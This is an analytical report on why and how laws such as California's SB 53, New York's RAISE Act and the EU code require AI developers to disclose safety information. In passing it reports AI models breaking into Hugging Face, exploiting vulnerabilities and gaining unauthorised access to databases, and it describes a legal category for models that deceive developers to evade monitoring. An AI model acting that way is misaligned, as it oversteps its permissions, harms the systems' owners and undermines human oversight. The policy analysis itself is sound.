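# Why Require AI Transparency? Safety, Ethical Duty and Public Welfare as Justifications

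## What AI transparency requirements are and the three reasons given for them

An AI transparency requirement is a legal duty to give specified information about an AI system to a specified recipient. The European Union and several American states now impose such duties on developers, the companies that build and release AI models, and on deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use a model on or for other people. The duties seem to have little in common. One company has to publish its plan for preventing a catastrophe, while another has to tell customers that they are chatting with a machine. Some defenders of these duties argue that disclosure prevents harm, others that particular people have a claim to the information, and others that society as a whole does better when it knows more about AI. The choice of reason affects who should get the information, how much detail they need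 and when the duty can lapse.

### The parts of a requirement

A transparency requirement has four parts: who discloses, what they disclose, to whom, and the consequence for staying silent or giving false information. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), a study of fifteen American disclosure policies ranging from nutrition labels to company accounts, instead lists purpose, disclosers, scope, format and enforcement. It omits the recipient because lawmakers seldom name one. American campaign-finance law in 1971 defined its audience as the electorate, and most statutes refer only to the public. That vagueness lets the audience change over time, but it can also mean that nobody designs the disclosure for the people who will use it.

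AI transparency requirements should specify who receives the information. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) distinguish three audiences for information about automated decisions: the people the decisions are about, the public, and competitors. A loan applicant might use the information to improve her finances or to game the score, and a competitor might use it to build a better system or to copy the existing one. Disclosure can therefore be limited to certain recipients, such as a regulator who reads a document that competitors cannot see.

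Penalties for failing to disclose do little by themselves. When *Full Disclosure* appeared, American factories faced fines of $25,000 for each failure to report toxic releases, but no one systematically audited the figures they submitted. The system lacked verification, a check by someone other than the discloser that the information is true and complete.

Most AI rules so far call for one of five things:

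- A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Laws usually demand it only of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.
- An incident report notifies an authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm.
- A training-data summary describes in public the data behind a model, without handing over the data.
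- Notices and labels tell people that they are dealing with an AI system or looking at something it made.
- An explanation of a decision tells someone why an automated system refused her a loan, say, or a job.

Only the last of these is about explainability, a word people often use to mean transparency. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, separates the two in its AI principle *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. Transparency covers disclosing that AI is in use and how it is developed, trained and deployed. Explainability means that people affected by an outcome can understand how the system arrived at it. A bank that published the full code of its credit model would be very transparent, but the code would not explain to a rejected applicant why they were turned down.

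Accountability is also different, and means that somebody can make the bank answer for what it did. Aula and Erkkilä (2024), in *AI and transparency*, point out that knowing about a harm may not help if existing law offers no protection against it, and that selective openness can make users feel safer than they are. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call transparency an instrumental goal, a foundation for accountability that often needs verification as well. An ethicist who thinks people have a right to certain facts would not accept that transparency is only instrumental, a disagreement discussed below.

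### From ethics guidelines to statutes

Compulsory disclosure is much older than AI. Sweden gave its citizens access to state documents in 1766, and the United States made listed companies publish standardised accounts after the crash of 1929. *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, a chapter of *Full Disclosure*, counts 133 federal rules between 1996 and 2005 that compelled disclosure for a specific public purpose.

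Transparency became a concern in AI through ethics codes. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of AI guidelines, 88 percent of them from after 2016. Transparency was the most common principle, appearing in 73 of the 84, followed by justice and fairness in 68. But the guidelines differed on what developers should disclose. Some called for source code, others for the limitations of their systems, and others for their investments in AI. A later review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe also found broad agreement on principles and sharp disagreement over what to do in practice.

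Binding law followed within a few years. In 2024, the EU adopted its AI Act and California enacted a training-data law. California's legislature also passed a more ambitious safety bill that year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then commissioned the expert group that wrote the California report, and in September 2025 the state enacted a law on frontier developers. New York has since passed its own law, as has Illinois, whose governor signed it in July 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

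Lawmakers often settle for disclosure after giving up on something stronger. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the California law lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Fung, Graham and Weil (2002), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, had already observed that disclosure policies begin as political compromises. Their later book describes how Congress responded after faulty tyres and top-heavy cars had killed 271 Americans. It sidestepped the dispute over how to mandate safer designs and required rollover ratings instead. A statute that comes out of such a compromise may keep the language of preventing disasters even though most of what it requires is disclosure.

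### Three arguments for disclosure

The guidelines differed in their reasons for transparency as well as in their contents. Jobin and colleagues found that most presented transparency as a way to minimise harm and improve AI. Some cited legal benefits or trust, and a few cited democracy and public participation.

Every argument for disclosure starts from an information asymmetry, in which one side of a relationship knows far more about what matters than the other. The asymmetry alone does little to justify requiring disclosure. A restaurant knows more about its sauce than its customers do, but that doesn't mean it should have to publish the recipe. The cases in *Full Disclosure* suggest that governments step in when the gap raises risks to the public, damages important services, perpetuates discrimination or shelters corruption. The arguments that the gap justifies a legal duty to disclose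 in the case of AI fall into three groups.

**The safety justification**

1. Some AI systems could cause serious harm, and their developers know more than anyone else about how likely that is.
2. Without a legal duty, developers will keep some of this knowledge to themselves.
3. If the knowledge reaches someone able to act on it, some of the harm will not happen or will be smaller.
4. The harm avoided outweighs the costs of disclosure, including any harm that the disclosure itself makes possible.
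5. So the law should require developers to disclose.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, a causal claim that fails if nobody reads the report or if the reader has no power to intervene.

**The ethical justification**

1. Some people stand in a special relationship to an AI system: it makes decisions about them, it talks to them, or its developer built it out of their data.
2. Respect, honesty or fair treatment requires whoever runs the system to tell these people certain things about it.
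3. Withholding those things wrongs them, even if no further harm follows.
4. The duty is definite and weighty enough for the law to enforce.
5. So the law should require disclosure to them.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, accept that explanations have inherent value, based on autonomy and dignity, but warn that this value is hard to administer or to weigh against accuracy and fairness. Babic and Cohen (2024) are more sceptical. They argue that current methods for explaining AI decisions often cannot reveal the actual reasons behind a decision, which weakens the case for explainability as a moral requirement and weakens it further as a legal one.

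**The public-welfare justification**

1. Buyers, researchers, voters and legislators all make choices about AI, and they choose better when they are well informed.
2. Developers hold much of the information, and neither markets nor public debate will bring enough of it out unprompted.
3. Disclosure in a standard form would improve those choices by more than it costs.
4. So the law should require disclosure to the public.

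Safety and public welfare are both arguments from consequences. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026), a philosophical paper on explainability, divides the arguments into outcome-based and procedural ones, which puts these two in the same group. They are still worth separating because they require different readers. Preventing a disaster may require only one competent official with the power to intervene. Improving markets and laws requires a large audience, or journalists and advocacy groups who read on its behalf, and the gains consist of many slightly better choices that no one can trace individually.

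Trust is not one of the three reasons, although it comes up often. Aula and Erkkilä note that people can trust actors who do not deserve it. They also note that promoting trust aims at popular acceptance of AI, and that this aim is in tension with holding AI's makers to account. If the aim is trust that developers have earned, the reason for disclosure is whatever earns that trust, such as safe products or honest dealing.

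### Telling which reason a law rests on

Few statutes state their premises. To identify them, it helps to ask to whom the developer owes the disclosure, what would make the disclosure unnecessary, and what would count as success.

| Justification | To whom | Unnecessary if | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Whoever can prevent the harm | Something else removes the risk | Fewer or smaller harms |
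| Ethical | The particular people affected | The relationship is absent, or those people knowingly waive their claim | They know and understand, whatever they then do |
| Public welfare | Everyone | The information gets out anyway, or nobody would use it | Better choices, research and laws |

If a company trained a chatbot on patients' medical records from a hospital chain, should the law require the company to disclose this?

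The safety concern is that the chatbot might repeat a patient's record to a stranger, or give dangerous advice because the records it was trained on were unrepresentative. A regulator, or a clinic planning to deploy the chatbot, would want to know which records the company used and how it filtered them. It is less obvious that patients need this information for safety, and announcing it publicly might even encourage people to try to extract the records. Outsiders can't settle the matter by testing alone. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it when prompted, so someone has to ask the developer. But if the company could show that nobody can extract the records and that the advice is sound, the safety case for disclosure would mostly disappear, even if patients were never told.

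Under the ethical justification, the company owes the information to those patients, and telling a regulator or making a general public statement does not fulfill that duty. California's training-data law requires developers to say whether their datasets include personal information, but a patient who reads "yes" still does not know whether the company used her file. She needs something close to what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to ask whether a given document is in the training data. They find that current policies require only descriptions of datasets, which are not enough for users who want to verify anything for themselves. The company would not have this duty if the hospital had asked her beforehand and she had agreed. Deleting her name may not remove the duty, since she might reasonably mind a company profiting from her illness even if nobody can identify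 her. The rule would serve its purpose if every patient learned the truth, even if none of them objected.

The public welfare justification concerns what institutions need to know, not the interests of any individual patient. A clinic choosing between chatbots wants to know which populations and years the records cover. Competition authorities want to know whether the hospitals sold one developer exclusive access, a concern Bommasani and colleagues raise about training data generally. Legislators need to know how common the practice is before they rewrite health-privacy law. A public summary in the same format for every developer would serve all of them. It would be pointless if nobody read it or if clinics could learn as much by trying the products.

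The reason for requiring disclosure therefore determines whether the same fact should go in a confidential technical file, an answer to each patient who asks, or a public web page.

### Mixed reasons and lasting rules

Most transparency laws and principles combine several reasons. The OECD principle aims both to improve general understanding of AI and to let people challenge decisions that go against them. Bommasani and colleagues defend openness about data sourcing on grounds of competition, safety, security and copyright. Combining reasons probably helps laws pass, since legislators who care about different things can vote for the same text, but it risks creating a duty too general to serve any of its purposes. Shen and colleagues describe a "specification gap" between the goals of data-transparency laws and the disclosures those goals would need. The patient who reads "yes" on a developer's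 website is an example of this gap.

The reasons behind a law may also affect how long it lasts. A transparency requirement is durable when it survives court challenges and changes of government and keeps producing information that people use. In the United States, the main legal threat is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Political threats include repeal, neglect and preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) describes states such as Illinois pressing ahead with AI laws six months after President Trump had warned them not to.

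Continued use is the least visible of the three and perhaps the hardest to secure. The chapter *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* in *Full Disclosure* sets a higher standard, counting a disclosure system as sustainable only if its scope, accuracy and use all improve over time. Company accounts, mortgage-lending data and school report cards met this standard, but reporting on workplace hazards and union finances had barely improved since enactment. The chapter explains that the costs of disclosure fall on a few organisations with strong reasons to lobby against it, while the benefits are spread across many people who mostly do not know they receive them. Under those conditions, a rule can stay in force for decades while its reports go unread.

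## Safety: how disclosure is supposed to prevent harm

The safety justification works only if disclosure changes what someone does, either a reader or a developer worried about how readers will react. Its defenders describe at least five ways this could happen, which depend on different people and fail for different reasons. Disclosure could give policymakers evidence, press developers to keep their promises, warn others of a danger in time, spread good practice from one firm to the next, or give employees a standard against which to report their employer.

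### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

The California report makes the argument most fully. It starts from what an international review by 96 experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, called the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can study it. If a government acts early, on thin evidence, its rules may turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for good evidence, the harm may already have happened.

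Only some risks pose the dilemma. By 2025 there was already clear evidence of AI-enabled scams and privacy violations. The hard cases were AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, where some experts expected society-wide harm within months and others thought it was decades away. Bommasani and colleagues think governments can act before anyone is harmed, because simulations and historical comparisons also count as evidence. People can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. But AI companies hold much of the best evidence, and they were releasing little of it. In a 2024 index of openness, major developers scored an average of 47 percent for disclosing risks and 31 percent for disclosing what they did about them.

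Their answer is a policy of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes how to put it into practice. The state trusts developers, who have much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims about the risks and about whether the precautions work. On this reading, SB 53, the frontier AI law that California passed in 2025, is an attempt to escape the dilemma by collecting the evidence that later laws will need.

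The argument for verifying what companies disclose comes largely from tobacco and oil, where companies had sound internal research on the damage their products did but told the public that the science was unsettled. Bommasani and colleagues are careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. They also argue for outside checks even when developers are honest, because developers can disclose only what they know and can't find all the risks of such a new technology alone.

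### Five routes from information to safety

The California report shows how evidence can reach policymakers. To argue that the risks had grown since Governor Newsom's veto in 2024, it relied heavily on what developers had published about their own models. OpenAI had written that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that they were needed. California enacted SB 53 three months after the report appeared, though it is hard to say how much those disclosures contributed. For disclosure to prevent harm this way, legislators and agency staff have to act on it, and they may lack the expertise to understand what they receive or the will to respond. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a federal government that has actively opposed the states'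 attempts to regulate frontier AI. More evidence may not persuade a government that has already decided against regulation.

Developers need someone else to hold them to their promises, such as a state attorney general who can sue or a customer who can leave. Once a safety framework is public, outsiders can compare it with what the company does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), on models that companies use in-house, expects disclosure to make developers adopt better practices and follow them more closely. But the promises may be too vague to break. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks and found that only three committed to publishing risk assessments on a continuing basis, while most just listed the kinds of risk they would consider. A law that binds companies to whatever they promise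 also rewards those that promise little. Breaches may also go unnoticed. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

Early warning matters because the people who could prevent the next accident often work elsewhere, at other developers, at businesses that have built on the model, or at agencies that can pass the news on. Tricks that get past one model's safeguards can often get past another's, so a developer that reports one may protect users of its competitors' products. But these people may not get that warning if the law defines a reportable incident too narrowly. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *California's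 first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the break-in. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition and widening it later, because trivial reports had overwhelmed reporting systems elsewhere. That seems reasonable for most harms, but the Hugging Face break-in shows that the law can miss serious incidents in the meantime.

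Companies may also fail to report. Some evidence suggests low compliance with reporting of vaccine reactions, even though it is mandatory. Bommasani and colleagues think reporting works best where the people filing reports also want the problem solved, or where the law protects them from punishment. Handling the reports can also be expensive. By one estimate, administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years.

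Good practice can spread between firms without government involvement. If one company publishes a better way of testing for dangerous capabilities, its rivals can copy it, and a company that doesn't will look careless. Bommasani and colleagues call this a "race to the top". It depends on managers caring how their firms compare, which usually requires customers, investors or journalists to make the comparison. Companies must also copy the practice itself rather than just its appearance. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which examines the documentation for freely downloadable models, discusses "safetywashing", in which an organisation discloses information or meets formal metrics that do little for actual safety. If readers can't tell the difference, firms will compete on appearing safe because it costs less than improving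 safety.

Finally, employees may know about a danger long before anyone outside does. Many whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of law, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may not violate any. If a company is legally required to publish a safety policy and follow it, an engineer who sees her employer skip a promised test can report unlawful conduct rather than just disagree with her manager. She still needs protection from retaliation and an official who will investigate. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments to SB 53 for narrowing the group of people it protects. An engineer who isn't sure whether the law covers her will probably keep quiet, which also makes safety promises harder to enforce, since the attorney general relies partly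 on tips like hers.

### What a disclosure is worth

Decision theorists usually value information by comparing how well a decision-maker can expect to do with it and without it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has a dangerous flaw, which would cause $100 million in damage. Ordering a fix costs $15 million and removes the hazard completely. Without further information, the regulator waits, because waiting costs $10 million on average and intervening costs $15 million for certain.

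Now suppose the law makes the developer report its test results. The tests flag 80 percent of dangerous models, but they also flag 10 percent of safe ones. Out of 100 models, 10 are dangerous and the tests flag 8 of them. The other 90 are safe, and the tests flag 9 of those. A flagged model therefore has an 8 in 17 chance of being dangerous, about 47 percent, so it is worth spending 15 to avoid an expected loss of 47. The regulator intervenes 17 times at a total cost of 255, and the two dangerous models that the tests missed cause a loss of 200. The average cost per model falls from 10 to 4.55, so the disclosure is worth 5.45 per model.

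Developers can understate hazards in their reports by rerunning a test until the model passes or by describing a failure as inconclusive. If they flag fewer than about 16 percent of real hazards, the reports stop being useful, because even a flagged model is less likely to be dangerous than the 15 percent needed to justify intervening. The expected loss then returns to 10 per model. At 10 percent, flags tell the regulator nothing, because dangerous models are no more likely to be flagged than safe ones. A regulator that still trusted the reports at that point would lose 10.5 per model, more than it would lose with no reports.

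| Situation | Expected loss without disclosure | Expected loss with disclosure | Value of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports, regulator can act | 10 | 4.55 | 5.45 |
| Developer flags only 10% of real hazards | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Honest reports, nobody can act | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Chance of hazard is 1%, not 10% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Damage would be 1,000, not 100 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

In the last two rows, the report doesn't change the decision. When the hazard is very unlikely, a flag raises its chance to only about 7 percent, which is too low to justify the fix. When the damage would be enormous, the regulator should order the fix with or without a flag, because even an unflagged model has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Information is valuable at intermediate levels of risk, where it could change the decision.

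The example leaves out any effect on the developer. A company that knows it will have to report a flaw may fix it first, so disclosure can have some value even if the regulator is powerless. But disclosure has this effect only if the company cares how somebody will react to the report.

### Does transparency take the place of stronger rules?

Some critics accept that disclosure can help but think it displaces measures that would help more. In *Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability*, Meehan (2023) observes that transparency laws appeal to politicians of every kind because they are a light form of regulation that leaves the public and the market to punish bad actors. Meehan argues that disclosure rarely achieves much without a funded agency, audits by independent researchers and serious financial penalties. SB 53 fits this worry, since it lost its safety and liability provisions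 before becoming law. ARI recalls that Newsom himself said it "does a little, not enough".

One reply is that the stronger rule was not available, because after the 2024 veto the realistic alternative to a disclosure law may have been no law. Another is that disclosure is a step toward stronger rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 should not be the final step and that California will need better ways of evaluating models and learning about serious incidents. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. This is weak evidence that disclosure leads to stronger rules, because a break-in at another company, an event the law did not cover, prompted the request. Meehan had also already warned that large firms can benefit from rules their smaller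 competitors struggle to afford.

The worked example suggests that the critics are right when a hazard is so grave and likely that the regulator should act whatever the report contains. Asking for another report then only causes delay. Hacking may be close to that point. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that models have now found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, which were hypothetical risks not long before. The evidence dilemma is a good reason to begin with disclosure, but as evidence comes in, it becomes a weaker reason to require nothing more.

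### Does disclosure speed up the race?

A more worrying objection is that disclosure could cause harm because rivals read it too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal version of this objection. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

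Suppose two teams each regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster, and their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. Under the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if each knows both. The danger comes from teams discovering that they are close, since a small cut in safety could then decide the race.

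Teams might also discover that they are far apart, and relax. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* analyses both effects and finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead nearly guarantees victory. In less decisive races, openness makes everyone safer. A race is decisive if the first company to automate AI research would pull away for good, and less decisive if the runner-up can still sell plenty of its own product. People who disagree about which of these describes AI will disagree about how dangerous openness is.

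What developers disclose also matters. These models concern capabilities, whereas a safety framework mostly describes precautions, and learning that a rival is being careful might reduce the pressure to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some support. In the experiment, pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps but carried a growing risk of a setback. People chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so, and were more likely to switch back if their opponent played safe. These findings were exploratory, reported after the researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Everyone could see their opponent's moves, so the experiment can't show what effect secrecy would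 have had.

Warnings about a specific danger are harder to separate from information about capabilities, because a company that announces its model can break into most software also reveals how capable the model is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds a verified hazard and can warn defenders, who then reduce the risk, while a competitor decides whether to speed up. In the model, the most advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if a competitor speeds up. A laboratory that gets no outside reward for warning, and would itself suffer from an accident, warns only when the benefit of the defenders' response outweighs the danger of a faster rival. Voluntary warnings therefore reduce the risk of an accident on balance, but large rewards for reporting can reverse this by encouraging warnings that do more harm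 than good.

Ding's remedy is a confidential channel to the defenders. In a numerical example with fairly generous rewards, a public warning makes the rival accelerate 61 percent of the time. Offering a confidential channel alongside it cuts that to 8 percent and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

Under a legal duty, unlike a voluntary system, a laboratory can't choose to stay silent. In Ding's model, the rival then always accelerates after a public report, because reports now also come from the most advanced laboratories, which would otherwise have stayed silent. With the same illustrative numbers, where the risk of an accident starts at 3.6 percent, a duty to publish every hazard would raise the risk by 0.2 percentage points. A duty to report every hazard in confidence would lower it by 0.4 points, even though confidential reports reach fewer defenders.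 Both figures assume that the duty doesn't discourage laboratories from looking for hazards. Publication does better if the good that defenders can do outweighs the harm from a hurried rival. The racing objection therefore counts against publishing every warning, but it doesn't defeat the safety justification.

### What the safety justification demands

Disclosure duties should grow with the risk. A report on a very unlikely or very mild hazard would change nobody's decision, and a small developer shouldn't have to write one. Lawmakers need a threshold that tracks danger, but direct measures of danger tend to come late. Bommasani and colleagues note that a developer can estimate the computing power for training before it begins, but learns the results of safety tests only once the model exists and the model's effects on society only after release. Computing power is a poor proxy for danger,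 but lawmakers can use it to trigger duties early enough to help prevent harm.

Information about a hazard should go mainly to people who can do something about it. For an unpatched vulnerability, that means telling the affected companies first and publishing once they have had time to fix it. Bommasani and colleagues often favour disclosure to the public, arguing that journalists, academics and ordinary citizens tend to notice technological harms first and that governments have limited resources. This is still a safety argument, because it treats the public as among those able to act. The argument works well for safety frameworks, where outsiders can help catch a broken promise, and less well for technical details that only a few specialists could use to prevent an attack.

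Disclosure requirements need verification, because slanted reports are useless and trusting them can do harm. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that evaluators may lack independence. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face break-in using credits that OpenAI had paid for. The investigation used $400,000 worth of AI processing, which few independent bodies could easily afford. California's legislature has passed a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Another pitfall is secrecy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses letting outside evaluators work inside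 a company, warns that unpublished findings could create a false sense of security if people took the company's participation as proof that its practices were adequate.

The duty should also end when the risk does, for instance when cheap defences have made a dangerous capability harmless. Similarly, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a developer could be exempt from some mandatory incident reporting if it had tested a model sufficiently before release and published a summary. But the developer shouldn't decide for itself that the danger has passed, so its duty to let others check may need to outlast its duty to report.

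## What safety-based laws require of frontier developers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since followed its design. Nearly all of SB 53's requirements are to disclose information, and developers do not need permission to release a model. In its findings, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) acknowledges that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care", but the law neither defines due care nor requires it. AEI defends this approach as a starting point, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

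### Who the California law covers

Under the law, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used for any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

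Revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sold very little owes only the lighter duties, even if its model is as capable as any other. The threshold was once $100 million, and an analysis for a California Assembly committee lists the increase among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The legislature also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will instead recommend updates every year, the first by January 2027, but legislators don't have to adopt them.

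The law covers only very large harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that harms thousands of people, one at a time, by giving them bad medical advice falls outside this definition.

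### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including which capabilities it would treat as dangerous, what precautions it would then take, how it uses outside assessors and how it secures unreleased models. The attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow its framework.

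However, the law sets no minimum for those promises. The California Assembly committee's staff wrote that an earlier draft prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. A company could promise to consider outside testing where appropriate, and keep that promise without having any testing done. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compares the law with ten principles for governing AI and finds only partial or vague alignment.

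Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers need to include only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A bank choosing between models can use these reports, and a rival developer can copy a better test described in them. But developers may publish the report on the day of release, which is too late for outsiders to influence the release decision.

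Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Nobody outside the company routinely reads that version. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. So a developer that sincerely underestimates a hazard has probably not broken the law, even though its report would mislead a regulator as much as a deliberately false one.

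### What developers must tell the state

Some information goes only to the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that manages disaster response in California. Large developers must send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the company chooses, and they give officials some evidence about models the public has never seen.

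All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

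The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file reports, though the Office doesn't have to review them.

These reports are the law's early-warning system, but they may not reach the right people. The Office and the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The law does not list other developers or businesses that have built products on the model as recipients. A state agency could perhaps warn them, but the law does not require it to.

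### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees have strong protection. Under the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), if an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

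California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report legal violations. A salesperson who learns that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can therefore report the breach. She has less protection if she reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule, because SB 53 protects such reports only when they come from covered employees. SB 53 covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people within the company, but not to journalists.

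Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, which depend on how severe the violation is and can't exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the chapter sets no fine for failing to do so.

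### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 and amended in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. A commentary by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes it as harmonising directly with SB 53, since both require developers to publish risk management frameworks and report safety incidents to state officials. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* lists the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, with the added condition that the model has some connection to New York. The laws differ mainly in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets higher penalties for repeat violations, and assigns oversight to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It did not adopt California's whistleblower rules.

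Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which KPMG (2026) describes as modelled on the California and New York laws and aimed at the same catastrophic risks. The similarities among the three laws may matter more than their differences. Researchers at the GW Regulatory Studies Center expect many frontier companies to comply with the strictest common standard wherever they operate. For example, a developer that must report an incident to New York within three days gains little by waiting until California's 15-day deadline to report it there.

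The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must comply with the Act by other means. When the code appeared in 2025, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined to sign any of it.

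| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties under the Act since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations (presumption) |
| Revenue threshold for the full duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Main recipient of the framework | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office |
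| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European regulator receives much more detail than the public does. A developer that signs the code gives the AI Office its full framework and a report on each model, but publishes summaries only where they help to assess or reduce the risk. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Reporting mainly to the regulator works better for addressing technical hazards than for exposing broken promises, because journalists and researchers can't compare a company's conduct with a document they haven't seen.

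CSIS notes that American states and other countries also disagree on key terms and scope, details that have often held up legislation. The European code, for example, gives developers five days to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one was hurt. The American laws set much shorter deadlines, but these don't help if the event falls outside the laws' definition of a reportable incident.

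### The first year under SB 53

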